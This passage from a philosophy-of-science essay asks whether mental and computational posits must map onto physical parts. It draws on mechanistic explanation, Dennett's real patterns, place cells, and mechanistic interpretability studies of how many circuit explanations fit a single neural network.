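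Even then, a neuron that behaves like an error signal may not be signalling errors. Eronen and Bringmann, in *On worms, mirror neurons and explaining human behavior*, describe a worm with only 302 neurons, whose connections biologists have mapped completely. Activity in one of its neurons can accompany moving forward or staying in one place, depending on whether the worm smells food. They make the same point about mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another monkey do so. Many researchers took this as a sign that these neurons help monkeys understand actions, but the firing alone does not show what the neurons contribute. To show that a group of neurons carries prediction errors, researchers would also have to change those neurons' activity and see whether the higher area revises its predictions as the theory implies.

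## Whether a real thing must appear among the physical parts

Neuroscientists who look for prediction-error neurons assume that if predictive processing is true, particular cells carry the signals it posits. Some philosophers generalize this assumption and hold that a theory of the mind explains behaviour only if its posits correspond to parts of the brain. If they are right, a posit that corresponds to no part gets no support from the theory's success. This requirement is much stricter than Botha's condition that the brain must "somehow" realize a mental rule.

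### The mapping requirement

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) proposed that the variables in an explanatory model of the brain must correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. Where one variable depends on another, there must also be a matching causal relation between the components. On their view, a model that fails this test may describe or predict the phenomenon but does not explain it. There is good reason to want some such rule, because a falling barometer reliably predicts a storm but does not explain it.

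It is less clear how much the rule demands. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015) quotes a separate paper in which Kaplan requires only that at least one variable correspond to at least one identifiable part. A model could then pass with one such variable, even if its other variables corresponded to nothing. That may be enough to decide whether a model explains anything, but to decide whether a particular posit is real, one has to apply the rule to that posit.

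Ross thinks that the rule excludes some good explanations. One of her examples is a type of model that describes a firing neuron with two equations:

dV/dt = f(V, n) and dn/dt = g(V, n)

V represents the factors that drive the neuron to fire, and n the factors that bring it back to rest. On a plot of V against n, each firing is one trip around a loop. Neurons with quite different ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane) can share the same kind of loop, and a list of any one neuron's channels would not explain what these neurons have in common. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, raises a similar difficulty about computations that recur across the nervous system. In many areas, for example, a neuron's response seems to be divided by the total activity of its neighbours, although the cells probably do this in different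 ways.

Kaplan and Craver could reply that V and n do correspond to something in the cell, even if only to groups of factors. Ross's example is therefore a better objection to another claim she attributes to them, that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding this view. Eronen and Bringmann give the example of a gas. Once we know its pressure and volume, the positions of its individual molecules usually make no further difference to what we want to explain. The philosopher James Woodward calls this "conditional irrelevance".

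### Grading a model of object recognition

In 1992 John Hummel and Irving Biederman published a model of how people recognize objects, called JIM, for "John and Irv's Model". This seven-layer network takes a line drawing as input. The first layer finds edges. The second finds corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions, which later layers use to identify simple solid shapes called *geons*, such as bricks, cones and cylinders. The network then determines how the geons are arranged and tentatively identifies the object. Like people, JIM recognizes an object easily when it is moved, enlarged or mirrored, and does worse when the picture is rotated.

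Some parts of JIM would do better than others under Kaplan and Craver's rule, and geons do fairly well. Kenneth Hayworth and Biederman tested them in 2006 using the fact that a brain region usually responds less when it represents the same thing twice in a row. They showed people pairs of incomplete drawings. In some pairs, each drawing contained a different half of the lines of every part of the object. In others, each drawing contained a different half of the parts. A region towards the back of the brain responded less to the second drawing when only the lines differed, but not when the parts differed. This suggests that the region represents parts, as JIM requires, though it does not show that the parts are geons.

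The second layer is harder to judge. JIM has separate networks for corners, axes and filled regions, but the visual cortex may not have separate areas for them. Hummel and Biederman also did not explain how the brain finds axes of symmetry, which is a difficult problem, and instead supplied the axes to JIM directly.

JIM could not work without one component that clearly does not exist in any brain. If a picture shows a cone above a brick, JIM uses timing to keep track of which shape is on top. The cells for "cone" and "above" fire together, and the cells for "brick" and "below" fire together at another moment. To synchronize the cells, Hummel and Biederman connected them with "fast enabling links", along which signals travel infinitely fast. They acknowledged that the infinite speed was incorrect.

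### Functional models and unfinished ones

Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that JIM explains object recognition anyway, because we can use it to work out how people would perform in new conditions or if part of the process were damaged. A mere description would not allow this. In his view, JIM divides the process by what each stage does, and the brain may carry out a stage through activity spread over many areas, each of which also does other things. He accepts that fast enabling links do not exist, but says that distant groups of neurons do synchronize somehow and that the links capture this fact.

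He also points out that many psychological posits meet Craver's own tests for a "real part" of a mechanism. Such a part has a stable set of properties, can be detected in several independent ways, can be manipulated, and exists under normal conditions. For example, some models of how people categorize things include "attentional gates", which give more weight to the features that matter for the task. Attention affects how people categorize things, how similar they judge things to be, and which details they miss, and experimenters can manipulate it with rewards or distractions. None of these tests requires finding the gate in a particular place in the brain.

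Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver take the opposite view of such models in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), arguing that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out, and becomes a full explanation once somebody fills in the rest. Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, applies this to Weiskopf's examples. He agrees that JIM needs its impossible links to run, but thinks they explain nothing and mark a gap that a later model should fill with an account of how neurons synchronize.

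Povich's main evidence comes from two models of categorization, ALCOVE and SUSTAIN, which both fit people's behaviour well. ALCOVE stores every example separately in memory, while SUSTAIN groups similar examples into clusters and gives surprising ones clusters of their own. In 2012, Tyler Davis, Bradley Love and Alison Preston scanned the brains of people learning which of two holes a cartoon beetle lived in. Six of the eight beetles followed a simple rule, such as that thick-legged beetles live in hole A, and two were exceptions. Both models predict more mistakes on the exceptions. SUSTAIN also predicts that people will recognize the exceptions more strongly than the other beetles, while ALCOVE predicts no difference in recognition. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, matched SUSTAIN's predictions about both mistakes and recognition, but ALCOVE's only about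 mistakes.

This evidence discriminated between the models, and Povich is right that scans can help to choose between models that fit behaviour equally well. But these models also make different predictions about what people will remember, so an ordinary memory test could help to choose between them too. The scans showed activity, spread over several structures, that rose and fell as SUSTAIN predicted, but they did not show the clusters themselves.

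Povich counts such spread-out activity as a part of the mechanism. Weiskopf thinks that if "part" can mean this, it is unclear what "mechanism" still means. Povich replies that a heap would still not be a mechanism, because its parts aren't organized. By this point the two disagree less about the brain than about the word "part". Both accept that something in the brain must play the causal role that a posit has in the model. It is reasonable to require this of anything we call real, since nothing can have effects unless something physical is going on. Requiring each posit to have a separate location is much less reasonable.

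### Real patterns

Kaplan and Craver start from the parts and ask what corresponds to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested another approach in *Real Patterns* (1991). He wanted to defend the reality of beliefs against people who thought a belief must either be an identifiable piece of the brain or not exist. In his view, a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data uses the pattern and is shorter than a complete list of the data.

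He illustrated this with pictures of 900 dots, in which black blocks alternate with white ones. A computer had reversed some of the dots at random. A complete list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. We could instead describe the blocks and then say which dots are wrong. If a fraction p of the dots are wrong, the most efficient code for the errors takes on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

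When 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, specifying which ones takes about 73 bits, so mentioning the blocks makes the description much shorter. At 25 per cent it takes about 730 bits, and the description is still somewhat shorter than the list. At 50 per cent the pattern has gone, since specifying the wrong dots takes 900 bits and describing the blocks as well makes the description longer than the list.

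Dennett's other example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Here is what happens to one group of five cells, where # means on:

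```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. Players call it a *glider*. Gliders are not part of the rule, and no cell ever moves. But anyone who knows about gliders can predict that after 400 steps this one will be 100 cells lower and 100 cells to the right, if nothing gets in its way. Without the concept of a glider, a person would have to apply the rule to every cell near it 400 times. People can also generalize about what happens when gliders meet other shapes, such as the "eater", which destroys a glider and then regains its own form.

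The example does not quite fit Dennett's definition. The starting position and the rule give a very short description of everything that follows, so mentioning gliders mainly saves work and need not make the description any shorter. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) uses a version of the criterion that avoids this problem. He counts a pattern as real if theories that include it are useful, and in particular if they explain well and predict reliably.

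### Sound, fluids and electrons

People who ask for low-level evidence about the mind often assume that physicists reserve reality for the smallest things. Physicists' treatment of sound in solids does not fit this assumption. Imagine a crystal as a row of atoms, each of mass m, a distance a apart and joined by springs of stiffness κ. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the distances of the atoms from their resting places, the force on atom j is

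κ(xⱼ₊₁ − 2xⱼ + xⱼ₋₁)

A wave can pass along the row, with each atom's displacement given by xⱼ = A cos(kja − ωt). Here A is the size of the wave, k measures how tightly packed its crests are, and ω is how fast each atom oscillates. Setting the force equal to mass times acceleration gives

ω² = (4κ/m) sin²(ka/2)

According to quantum mechanics, such a wave can gain or lose energy only in steps of ħω, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Each step is a *phonon*, or quantum of sound. A phonon is not one of the crystal's parts. Every atom takes part in the wave by vibrating around its resting place, so nobody could find a phonon by taking the crystal apart. Yet physicists can create one by firing a neutron into the crystal, and can measure the energy the neutron loses. This is how they have checked how ω depends on k in many real crystals, which follow more complicated versions of this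 formula.

Wallace argues that much of physics is like this. A small box of water contains roughly 10²⁴ molecules, and a full description of them needs about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, three for the position and three for the velocity of each. A description of the water as a fluid needs only a few smooth functions, for quantities such as density, pressure and temperature. The fluid is hard to identify with all the molecules taken together, because it is continuous and they are mostly separated by empty space. Wallace notes that physicists derive the laws of fluids by picking out the slowly changing, large-scale features of how the molecules are distributed, not by adding molecules together into larger and larger wholes.

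In current theory, even electrons are patterns in the excitations of quantum fields. Wallace describes the statement that a proton is composed of three quarks as somewhere between a forgivable simplification and "a story we tell children". Scattering experiments are still good evidence for quarks, but quarks are not in a proton the way bricks are in a wall. Physicists also expect today's deepest theory to be an approximation to something they have not found. So a person who believed only in the lowest level could not believe in electrons, atoms or scientists, and could not name anything that does exist, because that level is still unknown.

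This is a strong argument against the idea that only the smallest parts are real. It helps psychologists less than it may seem to, because physicists have largely derived the behaviour of fluids from that of molecules, but nobody has derived a theory of memory from neurons. Wallace writes that physicists readily accept a new higher-level entity, but only as part of a useful theory that they have derived or constructed from lower-level physics. Still, people believed in water before anyone had the derivation. Physicists wrote down the main equations for fluids in the first half of the nineteenth century, when chemists were still arguing about whether atoms existed. The derivation explained why those equations work and where they stop working.

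### Whether the criterion admits too much

We would not want to call everything that allows a shorter description of some data real. Twenty heads in a row can be described briefly even if the coin is fair. Caloric let chemists replace long tables of measurements with a few laws, though it does not exist. Dennett also accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, without either having to be wrong.

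A lucky run of heads doesn't help us predict the next coin toss, whereas a glider keeps its shape. Requiring a pattern to help with data that nobody used to find it rules out most flukes.

A defender of real patterns can accept the pattern that caloric theory described and still reject caloric, Lavoisier's fluid of heat. When hot and cold bodies exchange heat and nothing else happens, the total amount of heat stays the same. That pattern is real, and chemists still use it. But Lavoisier's fluid was also supposed to be something nobody could make more of, and in 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon seemed to produce heat for as long as the boring went on.

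Wallace's more basic worry is that if all the patterns exist, it is unclear what calling some of them "real" adds. If we mean only that they are useful, we seem to be back with instrumentalism. He answers that some patterns have laws of their own, and that this is a fact about the lower-level theory, whether or not anyone finds those patterns useful. In the Game of Life, we can work out a glider's next position from its present one, but we can't predict the cells in every third column from their present states alone, because what they do next also depends on the cells in between.

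This answers the objection for gliders and fluids, but a problem remains for posits that are supposed to cause behaviour. If a rat's map were only a pattern in where the rat goes, it could not explain why the rat goes there. And a rat with something in its head that perfectly mimicked a map would also have a map, since it would behave in the same way. Some psychological terms may refer only to patterns in behaviour. But a psychologist who says that a map guides the rat means that something inside the rat carries information about distances and directions, and that the rat uses this information to choose a path. Behaviour can be good evidence for this claim, but it is not enough to make it true. The pattern has to be in what happens inside the rat, though it may be spread over many cells and look nothing like a map.

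### Maps in rats

Psychologists did posit a map of this kind. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Edward Tolman argued against colleagues who thought a rat in a maze learns only a chain of responses, each triggered by what the rat senses at that point. In one experiment, rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food at the end. Once they found food there, they almost immediately made as few errors as rats that had found it every day. So they had learned the maze without a reward, which was hard to explain if rats learn the correct turns by being rewarded for them.

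In another experiment, rats learned a winding route to food. The experimenters then blocked the route and offered 18 new paths radiating in different directions. If the rats had learned only a chain of responses, they should have preferred the paths closest to the old one. Instead, about a third of them took a path that led almost straight to where the food had been, making it the most popular choice. This kind of test can distinguish a map from memorized turns, but there was a lamp near the food, and a rat could have headed for the lamp without having a map.

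Tolman had no evidence from inside the brain. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported recordings made in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, while rats moved about on a platform. Of 76 cells or small groups of cells, eight responded only or mainly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way. Researchers now call such neurons *place cells*.

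This was good evidence that a rat's brain keeps track of where the rat is. A rat that knew only a sequence of turns would have no need for such cells on an open platform, where it was not following a route. It was much weaker evidence that the rat had a map. A cell might fire because the rat recognizes a view, which would explain why the firing depended on the direction the rat faced. And even with a perfect record of its present position, the rat could not work out which way to go unless it also knew how places relate to one another, which a map has to represent.

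The recordings also did not show that rats use place cells to find their way, which took other kinds of experiments. In 1982 Richard Morris and his colleagues found that rats with a damaged hippocampus had great trouble swimming to a platform hidden under cloudy water, although they could swim to one they could see. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate place cells in mice running along a virtual track. When they activated cells that normally fired where the mice received a reward, the mice tended to behave as if they were already there. This is concrete evidence that the activity of these cells affects what an animal does.

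Place cells are not arranged like a map. Most studies have found that neighbouring cells in the hippocampus are no more likely to stand for neighbouring places than distant cells are. So the hippocampus contains no small picture of the room, of the kind Kosslyn hoped to find for mental images in the visual cortex. But it is more sensible to say Tolman was right that something in the brain tracks places than to say he was wrong because the map doesn't look like one. How much the rest of the system does what he thought a map does, such as letting a rat work out a short cut it has never taken, remains partly open.

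### A fully recorded microprocessor

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky could make sense of eight cells partly because psychologists had already asked whether rats have maps. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried to find out how far low-level evidence would take a researcher who had no such question. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Atari computers. Their simulation of the chip was accurate enough to run games and let them record the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Neuroscientists have no record this complete for any brain. Because engineers designed the chip, anyone could also check the results against how it actually works.

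Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They then disabled one transistor at a time, as the equivalent of a study of brain damage, and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the rest stopped only one or two games.

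No transistor has anything to do with *Donkey Kong* in particular, though a careless researcher might call some of these the *Donkey Kong* transistors. Many belong to circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding. To add two binary numbers, a circuit takes a digit from each and a carried digit. It outputs a 1 if an odd number of the three are 1s, and carries a 1 to the next column if at least two are. A game may stop when one transistor fails simply because that game, unlike the others, needed the transistor's circuit when it started.

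Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, much as a neuron's activity may vary with what an animal sees, but those transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical method for finding shared patterns of activity did better, picking out the chip's clock signal and the signals for reading and writing memory. But a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked would have had trouble telling which patterns mattered.

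Jonas and Kording had all the data they needed about the transistors but lacked a description of the chip at the right level. Engineers explain the chip in terms of adders, registers (small stores for numbers) and a decoder that interprets each instruction, and a recording doesn't show which transistors form an adder. Their tests could show only which transistors each game needed, and a game uses almost every kind of circuit at once. Someone who suspected that the chip contained an adder could have run a program that only added pairs of numbers, and looked for transistors whose loss produced wrong sums. That experiment needs far less data, but the experimenter has to posit the adder first.

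This may not fully apply to brains. A chip often fails completely when one transistor does, while a brain usually survives the loss of a neuron. Evolution may also have organized brains in ways that suit neuroscientists' methods better. But researchers have a similar problem with a worm whose nervous system they have fully mapped. They can switch on its individual neurons with light, yet according to Eronen and Bringmann they still cannot reliably predict its behavior from its nervous system. They make better predictions from videos of how it moves.

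## Artificial networks whose every part can be inspected

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have better access to their subject than biologists have to any worm. An artificial network is a long calculation on a computer, so anyone with a copy can record every number in it, repeat it exactly, and change any number to see what happens. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) think the obstacle to a theory of such networks is "not opacity, but complexity".

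Complete data about a network's parts may not be enough to show which posits are real, even though having such data seems ideal for anyone who wants low-level evidence. In one network with only six neurons between its input and its output, researchers found more than 45,000 explanations of how it works that passed their tests.

### Activations, features and circuits

A network's neurons are simple units arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer before by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The output is the neuron's *activation*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same, while the activations vary with the input. A language model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text. Besides neurons, it has *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier words to the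 current one.

Researchers can easily record a network's activations, but they most want to know about its features and circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use *features* to mean the variables in a network's computation, such as whether a picture contains a car window. They compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit both to explain what they can see. A feature is usually not a single neuron. A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections said to carry out a particular task. A full explanation specifies both the circuit and the features that its parts carry.

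An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is on. Logicians call this function XOR. The network has four neurons:

p = max(0, a + b), q = max(0, a + b − 1), r = max(0, a − b), s = max(0, b − a)

Its output is p − 2q + r + s, and it answers "yes" if the output is more than 0.5.

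| a | b | p | q | r | s | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If we delete r and s, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 0, which are still correct. If we delete p and q instead, we get the same outputs. The network therefore contains two circuits that share no neurons and work differently. One detects whether any input is on and makes an exception when both are. The other separately detects a without b and b without a.

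### Replacing an activation

An activation can track a feature even if the network doesn't use it, as with the transistors that tracked the brightness of a dot in the microprocessor study. Researchers test for use by *intervening*, usually by replacing an activation with one from another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which takes three runs. Researchers run the network on each of two inputs and store all the activations. Then they rerun one input, swapping in a chosen activation from the other run, and let the rest of the calculation proceed. If the activation carries the posited feature, the answer should change as if only that feature had changed.

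In the invented network, q seems to carry the feature "both inputs are on". When both are on, q is 1 and the answer is "no". If we replace that 1 with 0, q's value when only b is on, the output rises to 2 and the answer becomes "yes", as we should expect if q carries that feature.

Interventions can also reveal neurons that an explanation has left out. Suppose a researcher has found only p and q, and thinks that p carries the feature "at least one input is on". The researcher turns on b alone but gives p its value from the run with both inputs off. If this explanation were complete, the answer would change to "no". But s still adds 1 to the output, so the answer stays "yes".

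Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that some activations represent a property:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- The network uses that information, so that removing it makes the network do worse.
- The activations can misrepresent the property. Copying them from an input that has the property should make the network treat another input as if it had the property too.

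These conditions give a feature a definite causal role, which Chomsky did not give a mental rule when he equated its reality with the truth of the best theory. Researchers can also check all three conditions directly. But more than one account of a network's features might meet them.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for a computer to try almost every explanation. They call a method of explanation *identifiable* if its standards allow only one explanation of a network. Their main example was a network they trained to compute XOR, with two layers of three neurons between input and output.

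Méloux and colleagues began by looking for circuits. They ran each candidate with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations. A neuron like p in the invented network, whose activation can be 0, 1 or 2, might mean "at least one input is on" if we draw the line between 0 and 1, or "both inputs are on" if we draw it between 1 and 2. They kept an interpretation only if it was *consistent*, meaning that calculating a neuron's activation and then interpreting it gives the same result as interpreting the earlier neurons and then applying the logical operation. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, or about 536 each.

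They also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and searching the network for neurons that might carry the intermediate steps. They tested each match between a procedure and a set of neurons by replacing activations. 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each procedure, so the interventions did not determine which procedure the network used or which neurons carried it out.

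The problem was worse in larger networks. When the number of neurons in each layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for those that began from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for those that began from a procedure. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid match between a procedure and neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

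Anderson had shown that theories with different representations can predict the same behaviour, but he thought data from inside the brain might make it possible to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues had complete data from inside their artificial networks and still could not choose between competing explanations of how the networks worked.

But their numbers probably overstate the difficulty. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to tell rival explanations apart. When the researchers trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. They also allowed each feature only two values, but p may carry the sum of a and b, in which case both interpretations of p are partly right.

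Some explanations they count as incompatible could both be true. By their definition, two explanations conflict if they put the same procedure in different parts of the network. But the invented network contains two circuits, so a researcher who says that p and q compute XOR is mistaken only in thinking that nothing else does. Two different accounts of what the same neurons are doing are harder to reconcile.

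### Different circuits with the same function

Language models have too many parts for anyone to try every explanation. Researchers usually search for a circuit with a program that removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether different circuits found this way do different things.

The researchers used five models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. In the copying task, a model receives a series of unrelated words that ends by repeating the first five, and has to continue with the word that followed them the first time. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a mixed set as a control. They ran three searches for each of the five sets of words in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

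In the largest model, two circuits found with different sets of words shared on average only 37 per cent of their combined connections. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in four of the five models. One might naturally have concluded that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

Several tests counted against this. In the largest model, even two searches with words from the same band gave circuits that shared only 38 per cent of their connections. The researchers also took the connections common to all five sets of words and added those that the program had found for only one set. Specialized connections should have helped mainly with that set, but on average these helped with the other sets 81 to 97 per cent as much, depending on the model. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the sets was enough for at least 99 per cent of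 the circuits' accuracy. The researchers could also exchange activations between rare and common words without disrupting the copying.

To check that these tests could detect a difference if there was one, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, copying from the text in one case and answering from a memorized list in the other. By deleting components, they confirmed that six of these models relied on different parts for the two rules. The same tests then found differences in both structure and function. In the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed an accuracy advantage of roughly one to three percentage points, or specialization inside a single component.

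This is probably because the models contain spare routes, as the invented network does. A program that tries to delete p and q first will keep r and s, and vice versa. Small differences in the examples can change which route the program keeps. The circuit it reports is a real part of the model that can do the task, but the program might equally well have reported another.

### Equal accuracy in different networks

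He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, instead compared 30 small networks that they had trained separately to compute whether the number of 1s so far in a string of digits was odd or even. Each network had six internal units, and all 30 gave the right answer every time.

He and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer. They let a network process the beginning of one string, replaced the activations of some units with those from another string, and let the network continue. The replacement succeeded if the network continued as though it had processed the other string. When they required a 90 per cent success rate, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

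They did the same with attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and in five models of the same design that differed from one another only in the random numbers used to start their training. The models had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All six were right at least 98.9 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer. Each of the other five needed two, and only one of its 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough.

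They also worked out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim of this kind. Suppose the claim is that a certain set of heads succeeds at a rate above τ, and its true rate is μ. Each intervention then provides, on average, this much evidence against the closest way for the claim to be false:

D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

If researchers accept a probability α of certifying a false claim, they need at least ln(1/α)/D interventions on average, where D is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With τ at 0.9 and α at 0.05, they need about 180 interventions for a set that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and about 5,200 for one that succeeds 91 per cent of the time.

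In seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues registered 223 claims of the form "at most this many heads are enough", along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the claims. Showing that no smaller set is enough takes many more interventions, because it requires testing every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

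### Whether these results conflict

He et al. compared networks that had learned separately and conclude that networks with the same behaviour can have different mechanisms. Bayat Makou et al. compared circuits inside a single network and conclude that different circuits can have the same mechanism. The findings are compatible because the two studies compared different things.

Bayat Makou and colleagues hold that a structural difference between circuits is not sufficient evidence of a different mechanism, and He and colleagues offer little other evidence. Three heads in one model may share a job that two heads do in another. The count also depends on the chosen threshold. If the threshold is 90 per cent, a network whose best pair of units succeeds 91 per cent of the time has a circuit of two, but if that pair succeeded only 89 per cent of the time, the circuit would need at least three.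 During the second half of one model's training, the circuit at a stricter threshold grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two. It seems unlikely that the model changed its method twice. He and colleagues have good evidence that the answer can be in different places in equally accurate networks, but weaker evidence that those networks use different procedures.

Another apparent conflict concerns uniqueness. He and colleagues found a single sufficient pair of heads in five models, whereas Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, often found several sufficient groups of neurons. Yavuz was following up a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which a language model answered "Scar" to a riddle about who killed the father of *The Lion King*'s main character. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the main character's own name.

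Yavuz asked three smaller models questions with the same two steps, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question asking only the first step, such as which country the tower is in. This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the final one to the intermediate one, such as from Paris to France. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In one model, replacing all 12 changed the answer to 10 questions, and for 3 of these he found two subsets with no neuron in common that each changed it too. He found such pairs for 7 of 10 questions in another model and 7 of 8 in the third.

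The two studies set different standards. He and colleagues required success on at least 90 per cent of a large set of sentences, while Yavuz needed to change only one answer, which is easier when the model is nearly undecided. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Even if only one pair of heads is enough, a larger set that includes neither of them might also be enough. A circuit can therefore be unique by one standard and not by another, so a claim to have found "the" circuit for a task is incomplete without a stated standard.

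### The no-miracles argument for features

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that explanations of networks should also be *ontic*, meaning that they name only real entities. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the ether pushed a bottle into it, they describe a chain of causes, but their explanation is not ontic because there is no ether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that it is not obvious how to test whether a feature is real.

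Their solution is to use the no-miracles argument twice. They first argue that networks' very accurate predictions about data outside their training set would be a miracle if nothing inside the networks corresponded to real structure in the world. They conclude that a successful network contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They then apply the argument to the researcher's own explanation of the network. If that explanation predicts the activations in every layer and holds up when researchers intervene, its success would be a miracle unless it roughly matched the ur-explanation. They also hold that the ur-explanation is unique.

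A network's success is reasonable evidence that something in the network corresponds to structure in the data, but it doesn't identify any particular feature. Similarly, a successful manipulation may show only that some unspecified entity exists.

The results of Méloux and colleagues make the argument from the researcher's success harder to defend. The argument assumes that a false explanation would be very unlikely to pass the tests. But if thousands of incompatible explanations pass equally well, most of them must be false, so it is not surprising when a false explanation passes. The tests also give no reason to favor one of these explanations over another, since the likelihood ratio between any two is 1.

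Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their test is stricter. They require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations closely, whereas Méloux and colleagues only sorted activations into two classes. A stricter test would eliminate many of the rival explanations. But the explanation that matches the activations best is the complete list of the network's calculations, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves dismiss as not very concise or illuminating. That list is exact and unique, but it does not describe features. To describe features, researchers have to simplify the list by choosing what to leave out, and different choices may work equally well.

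The problem has also arisen in practice. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, report that two groups of researchers gave apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradicted each other. They recommend choosing between such explanations by qualities such as simplicity and success with new data. They also prefer explanations that are *hard to vary*, which they define as being at a local maximum of

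log(accuracy) − complexity

so that no small change to the explanation improves the balance between fitting the data and staying simple. This is a sensible way to set priors, but an explanation can be at one local maximum while a rival is at another. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

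The no-miracles argument is stronger when applied only to what the successful explanations have in common. In the Pythia models, many connections turned up for all five sets of words, and more than half of these turned up in every search. It would be a strange coincidence if these connections had nothing to do with copying. Researchers can be realists about the shared core of a circuit while remaining undecided about the rest. This position is similar to the minimal belief in molecules that Chen and Hricko thought Perrin's experiments had justified.

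### Whether neurons are the wrong level

Other critics of this research think the demand for low-level evidence leads researchers to look in the wrong place. Nobody would try to learn arithmetic by studying the transistors in a calculator, even though the transistors determine every answer it gives. Similarly, the critics argue, someone who wants to understand a mind should describe it using the distinctions that the mind itself uses. A description of its neurons and activations may be complete and still be useless for this purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge a version of this problem when they say that low-level explanations of a network may be hard or impossible to turn into higher-level ones.

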